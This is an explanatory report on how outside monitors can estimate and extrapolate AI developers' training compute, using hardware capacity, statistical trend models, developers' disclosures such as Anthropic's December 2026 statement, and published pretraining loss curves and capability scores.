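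With some outside evidence about a run, a monitor can estimate what share of the developer's computing capacity it used. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, a few months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that fleet could have performed 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The remark to Mollick implies that the run used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.5% of that. Apertus used a larger share of its machine, the Swiss supercomputer Alps. Alps has 10,752 GPUs, which could perform 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation, six times the developers' count for the run. Even the chips set aside for a project do more than train the final model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 9 million GPU-hours allocated over the whole project, while the logged training runs of the new models account for about 2 million.

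Timing adds another uncertainty, because developers use compute months before they release the resulting model. When Epoch AI compared companies' research spending with their final training runs, it matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. A monitor who divides this quarter's capacity among this quarter's releases will overestimate the training runs of any developer that is growing fast.

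A developer whose chips could not reach a compute threshold in a year has not crossed it with a run of a year or less. This test rules out only small developers, because at 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, about 640 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, and about 6,400 can perform 10^26. Any company with a larger fleet could have crossed the corresponding threshold. But capacity gives no lower bound on the size of a training run, because even a developer with a million chips may have spent the year serving customers and running small experiments.

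## Extrapolating between reports

A compute estimate starts to go out of date when the developer begins its next large run. Until another report arrives, a monitor has to extrapolate from old figures to the present. The methods range from repeating the last figure to modeling statistically how quickly it becomes outdated.

In all of them, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that 10^26 FLOP is 26 and a doubling adds 0.30.

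A hypothetical developer discloses the compute used to train its leading model, counting every stage of training. It reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then 5 × 10^25 a year later (25.30 and 25.70 in base-10 logarithms), and then stops reporting. The monitor wants to know whether the leading model has passed 10^26 FLOP, and assumes for now that both reports are honest. The leading model's training compute can fall, unlike that of the largest run so far, because a developer may replace its leading model with a smaller one that works better.

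### Carrying the last value forward

The weakest method is to assume that nothing has changed. If y is the logarithm of the last reported figure, the estimate t years later is still

x̂(t) = y

Carrying the last reported figure forward gives an estimate that is too low for a growing developer. At the frontier's fivefold yearly growth, it is too low by a factor of 2.2 after six months and 5 after a year. The method still gives a safe lower bound on the largest run so far. It also suits a developer that trains one big model and then spends a year refining it, since the old figure stays right for months, though it becomes badly wrong once a new run takes place.

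### A straight line through log compute

Two reports are enough to estimate a growth rate. If the developer reported y₁ at time t₁ and y₂ at time t₂, the slope and the estimate t years after the second report are

b = (y₂ − y₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

x̂(t) = y₂ + b·t

In the example, b is 0.40 a year, which means 2.5-fold growth each year. The line reaches a threshold with logarithm c after (c − y₂)/b years. For 10^26 FLOP, that is 0.30/0.40 years, or about nine months.

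The slope between two reports is more precise when they are further apart. Suppose each report has a standard error of 0.05, which puts it within about 21% of the truth nine times in ten. These errors alone give the slope a standard error of 0.07 a year if the reports are a year apart, and 0.28 a year if they are three months apart. With an error of 0.28, the monitor could hardly tell fast growth from none.

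With three or more reports, a monitor can fit the line by least squares. The fitted line may not pass through the latest report, so when the reports are accurate, it is better to extrapolate from that report using the fitted slope. The growth rate can also change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two slopes to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss.

An extrapolated trend also needs checking against the supply of hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year while capacity grew 2.6-fold, its share of the total would nearly double every year. A small share can keep growing at that rate for some time, but not indefinitely.

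### Borrowing the industry's growth rate

Many developers have published only one usable figure, or none for years. For these developers, the monitor can use the industry's slope, about 0.70 a year for frontier language models. At that rate, a developer at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in about five months instead of nine.

When the developer has a short record of its own, a weighted average makes use of both slopes:

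b = w·b(own) + (1 − w)·b(industry), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the developer's own slope, and τ is the standard deviation of growth rates among developers. In the example s is 0.26, mainly because the one year on record may have been unusually fast or slow. If τ is 0.20, the developer's own slope gets a weight of 0.37 and the blended slope is 0.59 a year, or 3.9-fold growth per year.

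The value of τ is a judgement. Epoch AI's interval of four- to sixfold yearly growth expresses uncertainty about the overall trend, and individual developers surely vary more than that. The trend is also based on the largest models at each date, so it may be a poor guide to a developer that competes on price, or to the ordinary models of a developer that also trains a few giant ones.

### A random walk with drift

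None of these formulas says how far off the estimate may be. A random walk with drift adds that. It assumes that compute grows at an average rate μ, called the drift, and that unpredictable changes accumulate on top:

x(T + t) = x(T) + μ·t + σ·√t·ε

T is the date of the last report, σ is the yearly noise, and ε is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Independent changes partly cancel, so the noise grows with the square root of time. If the last report has a standard error r, the uncertainty t years later is

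s(t) = √(r² + σ²·t)

and the probability that compute is above a threshold c is

P = Φ((y + μ·t − c) / s(t))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For the example developer, assume a drift of 0.40, yearly noise of 0.25 and a report error of 0.05. With noise of 0.25, compute would grow between 1.4 and 4.4 times in about two years out of three. Six months after the last report, the central estimate is 25.70 + 0.20 = 25.90, or 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The standard deviation is √(0.0025 + 0.0313) = 0.18. The threshold is 0.10 above the central estimate, or 0.56 standard deviations, which gives a 29% chance that the leading model is already above it. The chance is 7% after three months and 50% after nine.

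The report's error hardly affects this result. If the last report were perfectly accurate, the chance after six months would be 28%. Only 15 days after the report, the accumulated noise is as large as the report error. A monitor choosing between a more precise figure and a newer one should therefore nearly always take the newer one.

Outside estimates are less certain than lab reports. Epoch AI's highest-confidence label, "Confident", allows for being off by a factor of 3 either way, which is a standard error of 0.29 in log10 units. If the figure of 5 × 10^25 had been an estimate of this kind rather than a report, the monitor would have had to put the chance that the model was above 10^26 at 15% on the first day and 38% after six months.

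### When the drift is uncertain too

The calculation so far treats the drift of 0.40 as known, although it comes from a single year of growth. That year contained its own noise and two report errors, so the standard error of the drift is √(0.25² + 2 × 0.05²) = 0.26 a year. An error in the drift does its damage in proportion to time, and the uncertainty becomes

s(t) = √(r² + σ²·t + s_d²·t²)

where s_d is the standard error of the drift. (This ignores the fact that an error in the last report also affects the drift, which changes the chances in the table by no more than about two percentage points.)

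| Months since last report | Chance above 10^26, drift known to be 0.40 | Drift estimated from the two reports | Drift blended with the industry's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 9% | 14% |
| 6 | 29% | 33% | 48% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 | 65% | 60% | 83% |
| 24 | 92% | 78% | 97% |

Uncertainty about the drift moves every probability towards 50%. It raises the chance of an early crossing and lowers the chance that a crossing has happened by a late date. It has a larger effect on the range of estimates. After two years, the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.9 in either direction if the drift is known and by a factor of 11 if it is not.

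Uncertainty about the drift becomes a larger source of error than the yearly noise after about eleven months, which is close to the time between the two reports. In general, when reports are accurate, a monitor who extrapolates for longer than the developer's record covers is relying mostly on a guess about the developer's growth rate. More reports within the same year would not help much, because the estimate of average growth in a random walk depends only on the first and last points. Only a longer record or evidence from other developers reduces the uncertainty. Blending in the industry's growth rate does this, but in the example it also brings the even-odds date forward from nine months to six. The choice of growth rate therefore matters more than any refinement of the formula.

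All these figures concern the present leading model. The chance that the developer crossed the threshold at some point, even if its latest model is smaller, is higher. For a continuous random walk with a known drift and no report error, starting a distance a below the threshold, it is

P = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μa/σ²) · Φ((−a − μt)/(σ√t))

With a = 0.30, this gives 39% after six months. Real developers complete only a few large runs a year, so they have fewer chances to cross than a continuous walk does, and the true figure probably lies between 29% and 39%. A legal duty that begins at the first crossing depends on this higher probability.

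### A report that gives only a bound

A censored report, such as "below 10^26 FLOP", enters the calculation as an inequality. It would be a mistake to record it as 10^26, since the true figure must be lower, or to throw it away. The monitor keeps the part of the forecast that satisfies the bound and rescales it. If the forecast has centre m and uncertainty s, then for any value z below the bound c,

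P(x < z, given x < c) = Φ((z − m)/s) / Φ((c − m)/s)

Suppose the example developer announces after six months that its leading model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The monitor already thought this 71% likely, so the central estimate falls only from 7.9 to 6.8 × 10^25. The same announcement after two years would be more informative, because the monitor would have given it only an 8% chance. The estimate would fall from 3.1 × 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^25, and the announcement would also be strong evidence that the drift was lower than 0.40.

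The same principle applies when fitting a line to a mixture of exact and censored reports. Each exact report contributes the probability density at its reported value to the likelihood, and each bound contributes the probability of falling below it, Φ((c − m)/s). The monitor then chooses the slope and starting level that maximize the product of these terms.

### Forecasting how many models will pass a threshold

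Regulators also want to know how many models a threshold will cover in a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates the largest training run first and then fills in the models below it. Three factors determine the size of the largest run. Investment in its hardware has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI expects the computing speed that a dollar buys to grow 1.3-fold a year. The length of the run starts at 100 days and at first grows 13% a year. Together, these growth rates multiply to about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI continues in its median scenario.

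Epoch AI assumes that the other models will be distributed in size relative to the largest run much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with a few close to it and many far smaller. It extrapolates the number of notable models released each year, draws that many at random from the distribution, and counts the ones above the threshold. Several versions built on one pretraining run count as a single model. The three scenarios differ in how much developers invest and how many of them train near the frontier.

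| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The early counts depend most on how many models come close to the largest run. Later, when 10^26 FLOP is an ordinary amount, the total number of models and the shape of the distribution matter more. Taking the shape from one unusual year instead of another can change the count by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI also added up the power that all the projected models would need, found the first version of its median scenario unreasonable, and cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

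*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from a projection of total training compute and divides it among models of different sizes, with an assumed share for the largest. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's median is 80 models above 10^26 by the start of 2028 and 235 two years later, so its figure for the end of 2028 would probably be near the top of the paper's range. The paper also considers a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Its median forecast for that threshold is a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

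Nobody can check the forecast of 30 models directly, because developers disclose too few training figures for a reliable count. The available evidence suggests the forecast was too high. Starting from Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, growth of 4.6 times a year would have taken the largest training run to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. But Grok 4 was then still the largest run in Epoch AI's summary. Secrecy alone could explain this. Stronger evidence came in December from a developer that should have added to the count under both forecasts.

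### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some used considerably less, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and cited the compute figures to support the company's call for a lower legal threshold. The figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post.

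This censored report allows a test of the extrapolation methods on a real developer. The last Claude model with a reasonably good public estimate of training compute was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table extrapolates that figure 18 months, to August 2026, and adds two estimates based on hardware.

| Method | Estimate, FLOP | Below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
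| Line through Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Industry growth of fivefold a year | 2.5 × 10^26 | No |
| Same share of Anthropic's capacity as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the end of 2025 | 1.3 × 10^26 | No |
| Vladimir Nesov's guess for the Claude Opus 4 series | 3 × 10^26 | No |

The two crudest methods gave the right answer, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable. Carrying a value forward always errs on the low side, so it does well whenever growth is slower than expected. The line is based on only two models, released a year apart. Epoch AI inferred the compute of one, Claude 3 Opus, from test scores, a method that is typically off by a factor of 2.2. The slope of 0.14 a year therefore has an error of almost 0.4, and a slope of 0.5 would have been just as believable. Anthropic had also said in early 2025 that its future models would be much bigger.

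A monitor who used the industry's growth rate in a random walk, with a drift of 0.70 ± 0.20 and yearly noise of 0.25, would have estimated about a 20% chance that a leading Claude model would be below 10^26 FLOP in August 2026. McCandlish's statement would still have been a surprise, but the monitor would have had some warning.

Nesov, a LessWrong writer who estimates training runs from the size of data centres, had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP by assuming hardware equal to about 50,000 H100s and training at 8-bit precision. Running 50,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation would give a similar figure, 3.1 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits. The corresponding model had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which also gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D.

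The agreement between the two calculations was not an independent check, because estimates of this kind usually choose the model size to suit the compute. For example, a comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the size of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. It starts from 10^27 FLOP and assumes 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 1.2 trillion active parameters. If the compute figure is wrong, the parameter count will be wrong to match, which hides the error.

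After McCandlish's statement, Nesov revised the guess to about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute, 16-bit precision, 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter. Halving both the hardware and its speed cuts the estimate to a quarter, about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parameter rule gives 7.3 × 10^25. The developer's one-sentence statement changed the estimate more than better chip data alone would have. Nesov had inferred 8-bit training partly because the design of Nvidia's Rubin chips favours it, which was reasonable evidence of where hardware was heading but weak evidence of how Anthropic had trained a particular model.

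### What "most" leaves open

McCandlish gave no figure for any single model. "Most" means that the median release that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, but the largest could have used more. Nesov replied to backslashN that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. On this reading, the models below that level are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. Nesov used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0.

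The estimated growth rate depends heavily on whether the typical model or the largest is used. If a leading Claude model was below 10^26 FLOP in August 2026, compute had grown by at most 2.7 times a year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using the low end of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, raises that limit to 4.1 times. But if Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in June 2026, compute grew about sevenfold a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable, faster than the industry's trend. That comparison probably exaggerates growth, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not have been the largest model Anthropic had trained by early 2025. Still, the statement refutes the extrapolation only for most Claude models, and the extrapolation may have been about right for the largest.

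The statement also covers only models that Anthropic released during the year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosures, counts three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. Nesov also thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep training existing base models instead of starting afresh each time. For such a model, the total depends on whether the count starts at the beginning of the base model's training or at the latest stage.

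### The assumption that failed

The estimates that came out too high shared an assumption: that a developer spends its growing capacity on ever larger single runs. The compute of a run can be written as the developer's capacity over the length of the run, K, multiplied by the share f that the run uses. In logarithms,

log C = log K + log f

so the run grows at the same rate as capacity only if the share stays constant. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's capacity grew 5.7-fold during 2025, from about 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the larger fleet could perform 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used about 3.5% of what the fleet of its time could do. A run below 10^26 FLOP uses less than 2.7% of the larger one, and the models that took considerably less used a smaller share still.

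The rest of the capacity was in use. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on the day of McCandlish's statement. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote there that compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes the same shift across the industry. Pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, but developers now also rely heavily on synthetic data, reasoning training and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

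Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At 2024 prices, that would pay for about 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Either Anthropic trained a few models with far more compute than that, or it spent most of the money on work other than final training runs. The public evidence doesn't show how much of each happened.

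Better algorithms weakened the case for larger runs. Kaplan argues that they have driven most of the recent gains in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. Epoch AI had left algorithmic progress out of its forecast of model counts because the evidence was too uncertain, with estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A low count in 2026 would therefore have a cause that none of its three scenarios describes. In its conservative scenario, the count is low because progress disappoints and investment plateaus, whereas Anthropic advanced quickly and kept adding hardware.

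A monitor can allow for this by extrapolating capacity and share separately. Capacity has a fairly steady trend and several independent sources. The developer can change the share with each model, so the estimate of it needs a wide interval and, ideally, the monitor would also ask the developer. For example, Nesov had expected Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has put off until January 2027, to use about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov now expects 1.5 × 10^27, the same fourfold reduction as for the Opus series. That would still be three times the size of Grok 4's run.

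## Milestones read from loss curves, capability scores and announced dates

A developer that keeps its compute figures private may still publish test results or the dates of events in training. A monitor can use this information to judge how quickly the developer's models are improving and how far its private models are ahead of its public ones, but it is much weaker evidence of compute. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of pretraining loss, and several analysts have since tried to interpret them.

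### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability p that the model assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Log-perplexity is the average over all n tokens in the test data:

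L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Therefore, e^(−L) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token. The table shows e^(−L) for the values of L that OpenAI links to new abilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
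| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began to produce major mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Mowshowitz doubts that lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, because nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures tend to move together.

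### METR's two slopes

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published METR's analysis of the record. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight segments that meet at a break:

L(t) = L₀ − b₁·t before the break at time T

L(t) = L₀ − b₁·T − b₂·(t − T) after it

In the best fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The chart also shows OpenAI's unreleased internal model, but Cotra and colleagues left it out of the fit.

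Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months at the faster rate, but in roughly three years at the slower one.

The faster slope is based on only nine months of releases, so a single unusual model can shift it. GPT-4.5 and o3, which OpenAI released within two months of each other, differ by 0.026, which suggests models scatter around any trend with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the slope depended only on the first and last models in the nine months, its standard error would be √2 × 0.02/0.75, or about 0.04 a year. The 90% interval would run from roughly 0.09 to 0.22 a year, which is 4 to 10 times the earlier rate. The models in between narrow the interval somewhat. But the analysts also chose the date of the break to fit the data, which tends to make a break look sharper than it is.

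A straight line fits the earlier period poorly. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to the break. Over the next two years it fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3, or roughly 0.004 a year. Mowshowitz notes that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had much the same loss. Progress in 2026 was dozens of times faster than in this flat period. The factor of seven is lower because it uses an average rate that includes the early drop.

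Epoch AI uses a stricter test for a change of trend, which fits several kinds of curve to part of the data and compares how well they predict the rest. Applied to four measures of AI ability, the test didn't always find a break. On an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. OpenAI's record has so few models after February 2026 that holding some back for this test would leave almost none to fit.

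### What could have caused the break

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A monitor worried about AI speeding up its own development would want to know how large that smaller part is, but can't learn this from the loss record.

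The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that no new cause is needed to explain the break. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, a model from about March 2026 that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had spare computing capacity by then, so it could follow Spud with a few larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that a developer's biggest runs last three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time. gw does not claim that this account is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

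This explanation fits the flat stretch before the break better than a sudden gain from automation does. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has applied the delayed research and used the spare chips. METR's two slopes average about 0.05 a year over the whole four-year record, and on gw's account that would be a better guide to the long run than either slope alone. If AI itself is driving the improvement, the fall should continue at the new rate or get steeper. OpenAI's next two or three base models should provide strong evidence about which explanation is right.

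Part of the break could also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but considers it possible. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.958 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.054, but the chart would show only 0.006. Progress before 2026 would have been faster than the chart suggests, and the break smaller.

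In Cotra and colleagues' discussion of what further data would help, Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would separate two of the possible causes of the acceleration. If OpenAI's models all lay on one smooth curve, larger runs would explain it, whereas recent models that fell below the older curve would point to better methods. The plot wouldn't show whether people or AI had found those methods, or when. For that, a monitor would need the dates of the main discoveries.

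### Why compute cannot be read back from loss

Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly according to a power law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that depend on the model design and the data. Solving for compute gives

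C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

An outsider doesn't know any of the three constants. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own data either. Comparing two models removes A, provided that the developer trained both in the same way:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The table shows how many times GPT-4's compute a developer would need to get from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, calculated with this formula for several assumed values of E and α.

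| Assumed floor E | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 280 | 17 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 560,000 | 750 | 82 |

Evidence about hardware rules out the largest values. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could use at most 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a 90-day run, which is 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The values below that ceiling still range from 3.3 to 280 times the GPT-4 estimate, or from about 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Almost any estimate of OpenAI's hardware gives a narrower range.

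The floor also changes how much compute a given improvement takes. With E at 0.6 and α at 0.10, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.90 takes 1.4 times the compute, but lowering it from 0.76 to 0.75 takes 1.9 times. So steady growth in compute should produce smaller and smaller falls in loss. Instead, the fall in loss accelerated in 2026, so either OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before or its methods improved.

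### Better methods look the same as more compute

The law holds only while the training method stays the same. If a new method needs only a fraction 1/G of the compute to reach a given loss, the law becomes

L = E + A × (G × C)^(−α)

and the loss depends only on the product G × C, often called effective compute. No loss figure, however precise, can show how much of the product came from chips and how much from better methods.

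Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026, these compound to between 8-fold and 340-fold. At the middle value in the table, the lower loss requires 17 times GPT-4's effective compute. The newer model would then have needed about twice GPT-4's actual compute under the slow estimate, or a twentieth of it under the fast one. A twentieth is implausible for a leading developer, but the loss alone does not rule it out.

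Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency directly, though only on small models. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text.

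Other improvements matter more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the saving grew smoothly between those points, the exponent α would rise by 11%, so the design would change the curve's shape as well as shift it. A monitor therefore can't safely apply constants from small public experiments to a frontier run. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data on algorithmic progress, which would also help with this problem.

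Loss is more useful when a developer has also reported compute for some of its models. Suppose the example developer had reported losses of 0.90 and 0.86 with its two compute figures, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and now reports a loss of 0.80 but no compute. For any assumed floor, the figures for the first two models determine α, and the formula then gives the compute of the third.

| Assumed floor E | α from the first two models | Compute of the third, same method | Compute of the third, method three times as efficient |
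|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| 0.6 | 0.156 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |

The unknown floor now hardly matters, because a wrong floor leads to a compensating error in α. But the training method still matters, because the third model would be well above 10^26 FLOP if the developer had kept its old method, and below it if efficiency had improved threefold. A monitor should ask the developer how much its methods have improved, or simply for the compute figure.

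### Two developers' losses are not on the same scale

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4 in reply to Pachocki. Its recent values are near 0.24, while those on OpenAI's are below 0.8, but this does not mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

Loss depends on the test data, and the two companies used different data. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and a developer has an advantage on material that resembles what it trained on. It also depends on the tokenizer, because a program that cuts text into longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token removes the second problem:

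bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

At four bytes per token, OpenAI's 0.76 would be 0.27 bits per byte, so the unit alone can change a figure almost threefold.

Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and got a loss of 0.819, according to its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by Mowshowitz. That is close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. At METR's faster slope, 0.819 is four to five months of progress behind 0.76. OpenAI may still have a small advantage, since the test consists of its own code. Suleyman calls access to the test set a special case and suggests that developers will need bits per byte and different test data in future.

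A shared test set wouldn't suit every purpose. Patel and Han compared their small models by benchmark scores rather than loss because they had deliberately varied the training data. For now, a loss curve is mainly useful for comparing a developer's models with one another, and Mowshowitz thinks that comparison matters most at first.

### Loss and capability scores

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures behind the objection. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure that combines many benchmarks into a single score.

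| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either model but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

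A monitor can judge the size of these gaps by converting them into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models and about 6 points a year among other models. The 22-point gap, which loss alone would not have revealed, equals about a year and a half of progress at the first rate, or more than three and a half years at the second.

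Capability scores can differ between versions of the same index. Epoch AI's public index gives o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, while Anthropic's version gives it 149, slightly above that range. At 14 points a year, the gap of about two points equals nearly two months of progress, so a monitor shouldn't mix scores from the two versions in one trend line.

Capability scores and loss curves show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when the yearly gain in the best score rose by 90%, around the time that developers began to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was flat in those years and began to fall quickly only in 2026. Both records are right, because OpenAI first got more out of base models that were barely improving and later improved the base models themselves.

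The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year or more later. Many observers instead attribute it to AI coding agents, an explanation nobody proposed for OpenAI's earlier acceleration because agents were much weaker then. If Anthropic's loss was falling no faster than before when its scores sped up, pretraining can't have been the main cause. That would favour reinforcement learning as the explanation, though agents could have helped with the reinforcement learning too.

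### How far ahead the internal models are

A loss curve that includes unreleased models allows a monitor to estimate how far a developer is ahead of its public releases. The method is to take an internal model, find the first public model with an equal or lower loss, and subtract the dates:

lag = date of the public model − date of the internal model

The August 2026 model, one of three unreleased models on Anthropic's curve, has a loss of 0.238. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has a loss of 0.237. If Fable 5.2 was the first public model to match the August model, the lag was about three months. Without exact dates, it could be from two months to nearly four.

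The September model is a censored observation. If its loss is lower than Fable 5.2's and Anthropic had released nothing to match it by December 4, its lag was already more than two months and still growing. Leaving out such cases would bias the average lag downwards, because it would exclude the models that take longest to reach the public.

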